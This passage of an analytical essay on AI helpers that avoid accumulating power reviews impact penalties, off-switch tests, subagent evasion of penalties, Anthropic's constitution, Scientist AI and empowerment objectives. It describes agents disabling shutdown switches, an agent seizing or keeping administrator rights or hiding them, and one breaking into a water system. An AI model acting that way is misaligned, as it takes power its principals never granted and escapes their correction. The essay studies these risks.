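| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

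Only the off-switch test checks whether an agent will give up power. Reaching the goal there required disabling the switch, so an agent passed by accepting shutdown and forgoing its reward. Full AUP passed, but the version that penalized only losses failed. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without looking ahead, also failed unless λ was above 1. In a similar grid, Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with the never-acted baseline, agents disabled the switch when penalized only for losses but not when penalized for any difference. They warned that penalizing every difference can impede desirable change.

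The auxiliary goals contained no information about what the designers wanted, yet five were enough in the crate grid. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that actions which affect one goal tend to affect many. When λ was above 1, however, the agent did not reach the goal square in any grid. Reaching it ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The formula therefore penalized finishing the job as a large loss of ability, which is the wrong incentive for a helper that ought to withdraw when its work is done.

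These grids have only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) thought that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments, and built a game to test such methods. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread far.

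*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four tasks in this game. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones, and green cells did not affect its reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with what they would have been without the agent. This time the agent had a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration.

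On the four tasks, the AUP agent caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects as an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. It earned more reward on the first two tasks, less on the third and about the same on the fourth. An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, often caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent, but it earned less reward. It usually earned nothing on the one task where new cells kept appearing at random. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

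This was an advance on the small grids, though the main comparison used levels the agents had trained on. It also provides little evidence about accumulation, because the game has no money or permissions to collect.

The theory in the same paper suggests that the penalty can miss gains in power that are quick to reverse. Like POWER, the value of each auxiliary goal differs little between two states if the agent can move quickly from either one to the other. That is why the AUP agent could move a crate and put it back with little penalty. For the same reason, a booking agent that could grant itself administrator rights with one click, and give them up with another, would be penalized very little for taking them.

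### Penalties for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no tidy list of states, and nobody can calculate the best it could do for thirty random goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but change what it measures. A main model scores the available actions, and several weaker models, the overseers, score them too. The penalty for an action is the total absolute difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default. The weight λ changes after every step:

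new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was a full violation and 0 if it was harmless, α is the rate of violations that the designer will accept, and η sets how fast λ changes. If α and η are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations will not exceed α, as long as the default action is always safe, the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, and the system observes its losses. Adjusting λ this way removes much of the guesswork in choosing it, but the agent has to commit some violations before the penalty reaches the right level.

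They tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels choices for harms such as deception and theft. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the main model with no penalty committed violations in 21.5% of steps and earned 54.0 points. With a target violation rate of 15%, it committed violations in 12.7% of steps and earned 55.5 points. With a target of 5%, it committed them in 6.2% of steps and earned 39.5 points, not far above the 35.0 points for always choosing the cautious default. In a separate test on software repairs, weaker overseers also kept a stronger agent's deliberate misbehaviour close to a chosen rate, though the agent completed fewer repairs.

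So a penalty of this form can restrain a modern language model, but it no longer detects gains in power automatically. AUP penalizes greater ability whether or not anyone considers it wrong, while this method penalizes only what changes the overseers' scores. The five overseers scored harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. None specifically scored access or resources, though designers could add one that did. Overman and Bayati also regard the method as less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate.

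Developers more often penalize a language model for departing from its earlier behaviour. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), keeping a model close to its original version during later training can reduce the risk from a badly specified reward, but also limits how much value the model can produce. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that this kind of penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction. The penalty also measures change in the model rather than in the world, so if the original model would have taken the administrator rights, the new one can take them without penalty.

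Penalties on particular actions have the same problem as a very high λ. In *RLVP*'s (2026) experiments, agents trained on penalties alone completed no tasks in any run. The paper recommends using rewards for results to drive learning, and penalties only to shape how the agent achieves those results.

Other recent methods check permissions directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one guard that gives each action only the privileges it needs, and another that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites privacy tests that penalize an agent for using data or permissions its task doesn't require. These are closer to a test for accumulation than anything in SafeLife. In the paper's own experiments, even reading counts as a possible side effect, because looking at something can permanently rule out a change the agent needs to make.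 For the clinic, such checks are probably more practical than AUP, but somebody has to decide what each task needs, which AUP was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Good effects, bad effects and other people's options

An impact penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ won't help, because the penalty treats both kinds of waste the same. If the agent discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage the agent from using it. Overman and Bayati's version has the same problem, since an action that every overseer rates far above the default incurs a large penalty.

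Small actions can also have large effects that nobody cares about. For example, if an agent's every movement changes the weather, a penalty on every difference the agent makes would stop it from moving at all. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, instead of comparing two exact courses of events.

A designer could give the auxiliary goals different weights, or choose goals that people care about, but this brings back the task of specifying what people want. Naiff and Goel are more hopeful. They argue that people agree more about what counts as a large impact than about what is good, and that an unsure designer can treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. Lindner and colleagues propose that a large penalty could prompt the agent to ask someone. This seems a sensible fix for the booking agent because the receptionist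 could approve the good changes, though it would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

A deeper difficulty, noted in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that both AUP and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options. These often overlap with other people's, since a broken machine is no use to anyone. But if the agent cancelled a patient's only convenient appointment, its own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals might not change.

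### Power through a second agent

AUP measures what the agent itself can do, so it may not count another agent's power. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could avoid penalties like AUP's by creating a second agent. Omohundro had expected something similar from a system averse to changing itself. As Naiff and Goel summarize the result, a penalty on losing abilities still works, because the second agent doesn't restore what the first has lost. A penalty on gaining abilities can fail, because the second agent can be powerful while the first stays as limited as before. The second agent must act independently, since otherwise its abilities would count as the first agent's, and creating it must not itself incur a large penalty.

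This weakens AUP's penalty for gains in power, the feature that improves on relative reachability. The second agent could also be a person, since Naiff and Goel note that an agent could persuade someone to do what it wants. A booking agent that talked the practice manager into using administrator rights on its behalf would gain influence without any change to its own permissions.

One possible repair is to measure the world instead of the agent. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalize predictable departures from what they would otherwise have been. The penalty applies whichever agent caused the change. But it penalizes power only once somebody uses it, and someone still has to choose the features. Turner says in his dissertation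 that he has a method for reducing an agent's impact but none that reliably prevents it from seeking power.

### Doing nothing and naturalness

Impact penalties resemble the Daoist idea of naturalness (*ziran*), since both refer to what would happen on its own. They also depend on similar assumptions. Amodei and colleagues assume that people's surroundings already suit them fairly well, and chapter 57 of the *Daodejing* assumes that people prosper when a ruler leaves them alone. When things are going badly, both give a helper too much reason not to intervene.

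But an inaction baseline includes everything that would happen without the agent, even what other people force on one another. If the clinic's owner is pressing the receptionist into unpaid overtime, the overtime is part of the baseline, though it is hardly natural in the Daoist sense. The baseline is also a prediction of what would happen if one agent didn't act, while the sages of chapter 64 actively support naturalness.

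A penalty also doesn't change the agent's motive. The booking agent takes the administrator rights at λ = 3 and leaves them alone at λ = 4, but its wish to fill appointments is the same in both cases. At λ = 4 it is more like a drinker who abstains by effort than a person who has no craving. Its restraint lasts only as long as the penalty outweighs the gain. If taking the rights came to be worth 40 instead of 10, the agent would take them even at λ = 4.

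Finally, the formula does not account for permission. Suppose a doctor offers the agent administrator rights for one afternoon to clear some old holiday blocks. Accepting changes the agent's attainable values by 7, just as taking the rights without asking would, so a penalty large enough to deter the agent from taking the rights will also make it refuse the offer. If the doctor switches the rights on without waiting for an answer, they become part of the baseline and the agent incurs no penalty, but with the stepwise baseline it is then penalized for returning them in the evening. Designers could exempt any access that a principal has approved, but the agent would then have a reason to seek approval and might get it by persuasion.

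## Whether one can help without accumulating power

An impact penalty may be too crude to distinguish administrator rights that a doctor offers from rights that an agent takes. But the problem could also lie in the ideal of non-contending help, since an agent that wants to help seems to have good reason to want those rights.

1. Helping people makes it likelier that they get what they want or need.
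2. That takes resources and influence.
3. More resources and influence would usually allow more help.
4. So a helper that aims to help as much as possible has reason to gain both.

If this is right, a wholehearted helper can't also be non-contending. It must either hold back help it could give or gather the power to give it. The argument applies the instrumental convergence thesis to an agent whose final goal is to help. It doesn't assume hidden selfishness, because even a perfectly sincere helper has as much reason to gather the means to its goal as a chess robot has.

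### Testing the steps

Step 1 is close to a definition, but "want or need" combines two things that can conflict. A man recovering from surgery may want to go home but need to stay in bed. If helping means giving people what they need whatever they say, a helper can dismiss their objections to its power as another mistake. If helping means giving them what they want, those objections are reasons against the helper having that power. The argument is much stronger if helping means meeting needs.

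Step 2 is true of nearly all help, but although someone must use resources, the helper doesn't need to own them. A neighbour who mends a roof can borrow a ladder for the day. The person being helped can also keep control of the resources. If the clinic's booking agent points out a forgotten holiday block and the receptionist removes it, the agent has helped without gaining any new rights, though it has used a little influence.

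Step 3 holds better for small gains than for large ones. A beach with one lifeguard benefits a lot from a rescue board, less from a second, and probably not at all from a twentieth. In an essay on the desire for control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that agents have much less to gain from seeking power if their goals bring quickly diminishing returns, and that agents whose goals are bounded in time care about power only within that time. A bounded task, such as lifting twelve holiday blocks this afternoon, might therefore seem to block step 3 altogether, because administrator rights would be useless for it by evening.

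But there may be another job next month. Suppose the agent needs the rights for one afternoon a month, and asking for them takes ten minutes. An agent that cares only about today's job has no reason to keep the rights, but one that cares about all its future jobs saves two hours a year by keeping them. It could then lock out the clinic's staff at any time, even though it uses the rights on fewer than 3% of the roughly 500 working half-days in a year. So a bounded task blocks step 3 only if the agent's concern ends with the task. Even then, an agent that wants to be certain of success may keep checking its work, like Bostrom's paperclip maker.

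Step 4 also assumes that the helper aims to help as much as possible. Carlsmith jokes that nobody can fetch coffee "maximally hard" without being dictator of the universe, but few people want their coffee fetched that way. A good nurse looks after her patients well and goes home. She doesn't try to maximize the health of the world, or break the hospital's rules every time this would help someone slightly. As Thorstad stresses, agents can have several goals without sacrificing all the others to one. Designers may be able to give an agent a goal with similar limits, which is consistent with the idea of helping. Someone could reply that a nurse who could easily do more good ought to do it. Sometimes that is true, and in those cases the ideal of non-contending helpfulness leaves some good undone, but this is a less serious objection than that the ideal is incoherent.

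### When the gain in power is a harm

Even a maximizing helper should sometimes refuse power, because the people it helps may not want it to have more. In the earlier example, administrator rights let the agent fill one extra appointment every ten days, or about 36 a year. If the staff would rather lose 50 appointments a year than work with an agent that could lock them out, taking the rights makes them worse off by their own standards. A helper that counts everything they care about will therefore decline the rights.

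This is a good reply to step 4, but it only treats power as a harm to be weighed against the benefits, and the agent does the weighing. An agent that expected the rights to fill 500 appointments could take them without asking the staff, who might have disputed the estimate. It could also try to reduce the harm. If the harm were only the staff's distress at knowing about the rights, the agent could avoid it by taking them secretly. On the republican view of freedom, secrecy wouldn't help, since the staff are worse off as soon as the agent is able to lock them out. But the agent could still persuade the staff to accept its rights. If they sincerely did, the harm might really be gone, and the agent would have gained influence by removing it.

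A safer design forbids the helper to act without permission, however large the benefit. The AI company Anthropic uses limits of this kind in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Its short list of "hard constraints" includes never assisting an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. These constraints restrict the model's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. The ban on assisting a bioweapons attack, for example, doesn't direct the model to do whatever it takes to prevent such attacks. Because the model can always refuse, it can obey every constraint at once.

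A non-contending helper with the goal of minimizing accumulated power in the world would have a reason to gather power itself, to stop others from gathering more. A helper that only limits its own accumulation has no such reason. It can try to do as much good as possible within that limit without contradicting itself, so the argument that non-contending helpfulness is incoherent fails. It may still look for gaps in the limit, so the exact wording is important.

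### Granted or taken, used or kept

We can ask of any access how the agent got it and what happens to it afterwards. For the administrator rights, the answers combine as follows.

| | Returned after the job | Kept after the job |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | A doctor turns on the rights for an afternoon, and the agent gives them back | A doctor turns on the rights for an afternoon, and the agent finds a reason to keep them |
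| Taken | The agent gives itself the rights overnight, lifts the block and gives them up | The agent gives itself the rights and holds on to them |

If the job needed the rights, only the two cases in the last column are accumulation. But an agent that gives itself the rights overnight also does something wrong, because that decision belonged to the staff. A definition that mentions only accumulation would miss this, and formal models can miss it too. In Tarsney's model, an agent judges a position only by what it can achieve from there, ignoring its own past choices, so rights it took are worth exactly as much as rights a doctor gave it. The difference matters to the doctor because she could have refused to grant the rights.

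A lifeguard shows how much power a non-contending helper might hold. She can order everyone out of the sea and grip a panicking swimmer who is trying to push her away. The council that runs the beach gave her this authority, everyone can see her chair and flags, and she lets go of the swimmer once they reach the sand. She doesn't use her power for most of the day, and if she could keep only the power she was using, she would lose it between rescues. Her task therefore has to include being ready. However, the booking agent could use readiness to justify keeping any permission, by describing it as preparation for something. The council, not the lifeguard, should decide how much readiness the beach needs.

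A doctor with emergency authority can treat an unconscious patient without his consent. The justification has to be that he would almost certainly agree, and that she is following a general rule which people could debate beforehand. But once he wakes up, if she alone decides when he is fit to refuse treatment, she can extend her authority by judging him still confused. An agent with emergency powers would have the same opportunity, so somebody else must be able to end those powers.

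### A disaster that only a more powerful helper could prevent

An agent that monitors a town's water supply might detect poison and find that nobody answers its calls. It could break into the control system and close the main valve, but an agent that never takes access it wasn't given will let the poisoned water through. Anthropic accepts losses of this kind. Under its constitution, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's bioweapons attack, because Anthropic thinks the predictability is worth it. Anthropic also gives reasons for caution when the model finds evidence of a massive fraud during its work. The model often has little context, may not know who is already dealing with the matter, and can't always check what it has found.

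Whether such caution does more good than harm depends partly on how often the agent is right. Suppose closing the valve does 100 units of good when the poison is real and 5 units of harm when it isn't, because hospitals and fire engines need water. Closing it then does more good than harm on average if more than one alarm in 21 is real. A decent detector could easily beat that, so the rule looks too strict on this calculation. But the calculation leaves out that anyone who can fake the alarm can make the agent break in, and that the owners of an agent that breaks in whenever it is sure enough can't rely on it to stay out of anything.

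The town can recover much of the lost help by granting power in advance. It could let the agent close one valve for one hour, with a siren that sounds when it does. This works for emergencies that people foresee, but not for a disaster that nobody foresaw and that only a helper with years of gathered resources could prevent. There the non-contending helper fails people badly, and I see no definition that avoids this without also allowing the agent to accumulate power.

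### A million copies

Each of a million copies of an assistant might keep ten dollars left over from its budget and a login to a different business. No single owner would worry much about that, but together the copies would have ten million dollars and access to a million businesses.

If the copies have the same goal and can message one another, it makes sense to test them as a group. Even copies that can't communicate may make the same choice in the same circumstances, so they could all use their logins on the same day. An allowance that is harmless for one agent may therefore be far too large when every copy has it. The group should also include any agent that a helper creates.

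### A principal who wants power

Suppose the manager of a medical practice asks its booking agent to route every message between the doctors through her and to hide any complaints about her. The agent gains nothing and gives back all its access when the work is done, but the manager gains power over the doctors. An agent that avoids accumulating power for itself but will gather it for anyone who asks is a very convenient tool for people contending for power.

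People who tried to seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. Anthropic is concerned that AI could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers, officials and citizens. The constitution therefore asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

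But a helper can't refuse everyone who wants an advantage, since helping a baker attract more customers than the shop across the street is ordinary work. Anthropic suggests checking whether the method is widely recognized as fair, whether the resulting power is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. Scale and reversibility also matter. The manager's scheme is small, but it depends on concealment and leaves the doctors no way to object.

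These tests require judgement, and a model that applies them for millions of principals has a sort of veto over what they do. This veto is less dangerous than the power to act, because a principal who gets a refusal can do the work herself or ask someone else. It becomes more dangerous if every assistant uses the same model and people no longer remember how to do the work.

### Competition from agents that contend

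Suppose two agents provide the same service and start with the same resources. A restrained agent returns its surplus to its owners, while its rival reinvests and grows by 5% every quarter. After ten years the rival is about seven times as large. The restrained agent could lose all its customers to the rival without ever contending with it, so the *Daodejing*'s assurance that no one can contend with people who do not contend is little help here.

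In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith considers the long-run version of this problem. If competition rewards power, sacrificing some goodness for power may help a competitor win whenever it has the chance. One reply is Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can do whatever their ruthless rivals do and differ only in how they finally use the resources. A non-contending helper can't rely on this reply, because it would have to copy its rivals' accumulation of power. Carlsmith says ethical limits on conduct may remain a competitive disadvantage even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend.

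The disadvantage may be smaller for agents that work for someone else. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it, as when parents hire a guard to protect their children. The guard needn't become rich for the children to be safe. Similarly, a non-contending agent could work for an ambitious company that keeps the profits and stays competitive. But the companies would still compete with each other, and a company may earn more from an agent that never waits for permission. Customers might prefer the restrained agent if they could check what each agent keeps and the price difference were small.

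Some contests leave everyone worse off. Carlsmith's example is an arms race in which all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so each has a reason to accept limits that also bind the others. He thinks the harder case is an imagined "locust", an agent that only wants to consume and grow as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and other agents have nothing to offer it in return for slowing down. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least from locusts, despite the risks of imposing them. A reader of the talk replied that defence will probably be easier than attack. If so, restrained agents could protect what they have without matching the locusts' growth, but nobody knows yet whether defence will be easier.

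Rules against accumulating power need an enforcer, and one strong enough to stop every power-seeking agent would be very powerful itself. Spreading that power would help. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that a group of countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. Bengio now thinks that people using AI to concentrate power may be a likelier catastrophe than AI escaping control by accident. Without such an agreement, restrained agents may survive where customers can check for restraint and care about it, but probably not where the fastest-growing agent wins.

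### Helpers that only answer questions

A helper that only answers questions can leave all the money and permissions with the person asking. Bengio calls his proposal for such a helper Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced the proposal, traces dangerous agency to a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). The design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals and greatly limits the affordances.

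*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal argument. The system it describes estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, a property called consequence invariance. This avoids step 4 because training never favours a predictor for doing more good, so the predictor has no incentive to acquire the means to do so.

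Separate code then decides whether to release each answer. It withholds the answer if

logit P(harm, if released) − logit P(harm, if withheld) ≥ α

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the designers choose the threshold α. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, its logit rises by about 1.1, so the code withholds the answer when α is 1.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated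 false answers, which random errors rarely produce. C should be small because training doesn't reward such a pattern. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has yet built such a system at full scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

Work on the system has gone more slowly than work on the theory. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

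The obvious objection is that answers also affect events. Imagine that depositors ask a trusted predictor how likely their bank is to fail. If it answers 5%, they leave their money in, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it answers 90%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance becomes 90%. Both answers are accurate, so the predictor can't choose between them on honesty alone.

Bengio and colleagues anticipate this. The predictor treats the release of an answer as an event with its own effects, and the separate code looks for an answer that will still be true after its release. If several qualify, the code chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. This is a good response to the worry that the predictor has hidden goals. But choosing 5% still saves the bank, so the influence remains and belongs to whoever writes the rules.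 Withholding an answer can also affect events. The formula treats it as the safe option, which it may not be for a parent asking whether a child's symptoms are urgent, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

An answer can also lead people to build something more dangerous than the predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer, where the answer might include building an agent. The predictor could also become part of an agent, much as a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player if someone always makes the move it rates highest. Bengio now hopes to do this deliberately. He told Wiblin that one can ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose actions accordingly. He expects similar guarantees to hold, but the 2026 proof doesn't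 cover agents built on the predictor, misuse, or several predictors interacting. If such an agent had to fill as many appointments as possible, it might well choose to get administrator rights, unless its safety goal ruled that out.

Predictors face competition too. "Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI" argues that a system that can't explore or experiment will always trail rivals that can. Bengio thinks his system might be more capable because it is trained to find the truth. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would be investing more in the approach. Bengio replied that they are too focused on short-term survival to try something different.

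### A definition and its price

The most defensible definition of non-contending helpfulness makes restraint a condition on how the helper acts. A non-contending helper benefits its principals and others by their own standards, using only resources and influence knowingly granted by people entitled to grant them. It uses no more than it needs to do its task and to stay as ready as they have asked it to be, and it returns what is left when the task ends. Someone other than the helper can decide that the task has ended. These limits apply to the helper, its copies and any agents it creates as a group. The helper also refuses to help a principal gain power over others by unfair or hidden means, or gain power that nobody can check.

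The lifeguard meets this definition, and so does an agent that accepts administrator rights for an afternoon. Carlsmith points out that being willing to accept power if it were free and legitimate is very different from actively trying to get it. The definition works less well for influence, because people can come to rely on a helper without deciding to grant it anything.

Such a helper is slower, because it waits for permission it could have done without. It is also less skilled, because it may have to discard records that would have made the next job easier. It turns away some of its principals' requests and may lose work to rivals that accept them. A clinic that uses one to manage its diary might lose a few dozen appointments a year as a result. If the helper manages a town's water supply, people could die, which is a good reason to settle emergency powers before anyone needs them.

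## Help that widens other people's choices

To benefit people by their own standards, a helper has to know those standards, and it may guess wrong. One proposal is to avoid guessing and instead increase what people are able to do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could work out where the person is going and carry them there, or it could clear a path. Clearing a path helps wherever the person is going and lets them walk there themselves.

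Where an impact penalty discourages an agent from gaining power, this objective rewards it for giving power to somebody else.

### Options measured in bits

The usual measure of human empowerment comes from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 that we treat the world as a communication channel. A person's actions go in at one end and later states of the world come out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the person's actions could carry about the state some number of steps later:

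E = the maximum of [H(later state) − H(later state, given the actions)]

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The maximum runs over every way the person might choose their actions.

Suppose a person has four buttons that each open a different door. If they press each button equally often, an observer who can't see the buttons has 2 bits of uncertainty about which door will open. An observer who sees the press has none, so the person's empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, there are three possible outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a random door opens whatever the person presses, seeing the press leaves the observer's uncertainty at 2 bits, so empowerment is zero.

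An assistant can therefore raise a person's empowerment by unlocking doors or making the buttons more reliable, without knowing which door the person wants. But the measure doesn't account for how much anyone cares about what is behind each door, so a broom cupboard counts as much as the way out.

### From gridworlds to coding assistants

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid. A simulated person tried to reach a randomly chosen square, hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. Some assistants inferred the goal from the person's movements, while another moved the blocks to raise the person's empowerment. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in those successful trials.

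| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

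Inferring the goal was faster when it worked, but it failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the block stayed there.

The researchers also had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that couldn't see the flags adjusted the player's controls. Computing empowerment during a game would have taken too long, so the copilot simulated ten random continuations from each position and earned a small bonus when they ended far apart. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that had no bonus. When the bonus was too large, however, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can reach many more places from the air than from the ground.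 This kept the player's options open but prevented the player from landing.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer and Malinowski, 2021) used a simpler quantity, the number of states another agent can reach. In three environments, the paper's agents did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in larger settings by changing what it measures. Their "effective empowerment" is the influence that a person's actions have given how the person actually behaves, added up over time with a discount. Neural networks estimate it by comparing two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. The researchers tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with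 a program that imitates human players standing in for the person. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring rewards | Du and colleagues' method | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Neither of the older methods clearly beat a random partner, so they were weak baselines. But the new assistant did learn to follow. In one kitchen, it waited for the other cook to put an onion in a pot, then added its own to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

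Unlike the older measure, effective empowerment doesn't count options that nobody uses, which is a serious drawback. Chapter 80 of the *Daodejing* describes a small state whose people have boats and carriages but no occasion to ride in them. An assistant could burn the boats without reducing these people's effective empowerment, though their power would fall by the older measure. The same is true of removing an off switch that people would press only in an emergency.

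In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real people with a coding assistant. They reasoned that programmers have little influence on the result while typing predictable code, so they trained the assistant to finish the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. For each half-written program in the training data, they found the longest continuation to which a language model still assigned a high enough probability, and trained the assistant to suggest exactly that much. They did not need people to rate the data.

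Eighteen programmers then tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), without knowing which was which. 78% said they would rather use the trained one, though it made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333). They accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1%, against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study used a small model on competition problems, and current agents often write a whole program from one instruction, which leaves far fewer places to stop. The length of a predictable stretch of code is also only a rough proxy for empowerment.

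Conversation is harder still, because there is no obvious list of states. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found potential for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants and called for assistants that support people's long-term empowerment. In *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, Manir and Oates (2026) score replies for helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy, and subtract points for dependency and coercion. Their system generates several replies and uses this score to choose among them. On the same score, it did better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning by 0.25 and one trained on preferences by 0.07. Some gain was likely, because the score used to grade the replies had also helped choose them.

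### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Most of these assistants serve one person, who is assumed to act sensibly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective for an agent among many people who make mistakes. The agent, which they call a robot, models how the world works and how people would behave if they had various goals, but it forms no beliefs about which goals they have.

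For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would attain it. The estimate allows for the person's errors and habits, and for what they expect others to do. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ X, where X is the sum of V(g)² over all the goals

X is roughly the number of goals the person can choose to attain. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2 and W = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, whose four possible results are all different, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and W = 0. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases. Squaring the probabilities makes the robot prefer a few reliable options to many unreliable ones.

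The robot then combines everyone's power into one reward:

U = −(the sum of 1/X over all the people)^η

η is slightly more than 1, which discourages the robot from giving up too much of people's power now for more later. A person with X = 100 subtracts very little from the reward, and a person with X = 1 subtracts a lot. If two people each have one choice between two outcomes, X is 2 for both and the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum is above 1 and the reward is lower than before, however much power the other person gains.

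Finally, the robot uses "soft" maximization, which means it adds up its expected rewards over time and favours actions with a higher total, without always taking the best one. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, an action with an expected total of −1 is 32 times as likely as one with a total of −2. They expect their measure to leave out some of what matters about power, and a robot that pushed the measure as high as possible might destroy what the measure leaves out.

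In a small grid used to test the objective, a locked door stood between a simulated person and the person's goal. The robot didn't know the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way so the person could get past. It received no separate reward for any of these steps.

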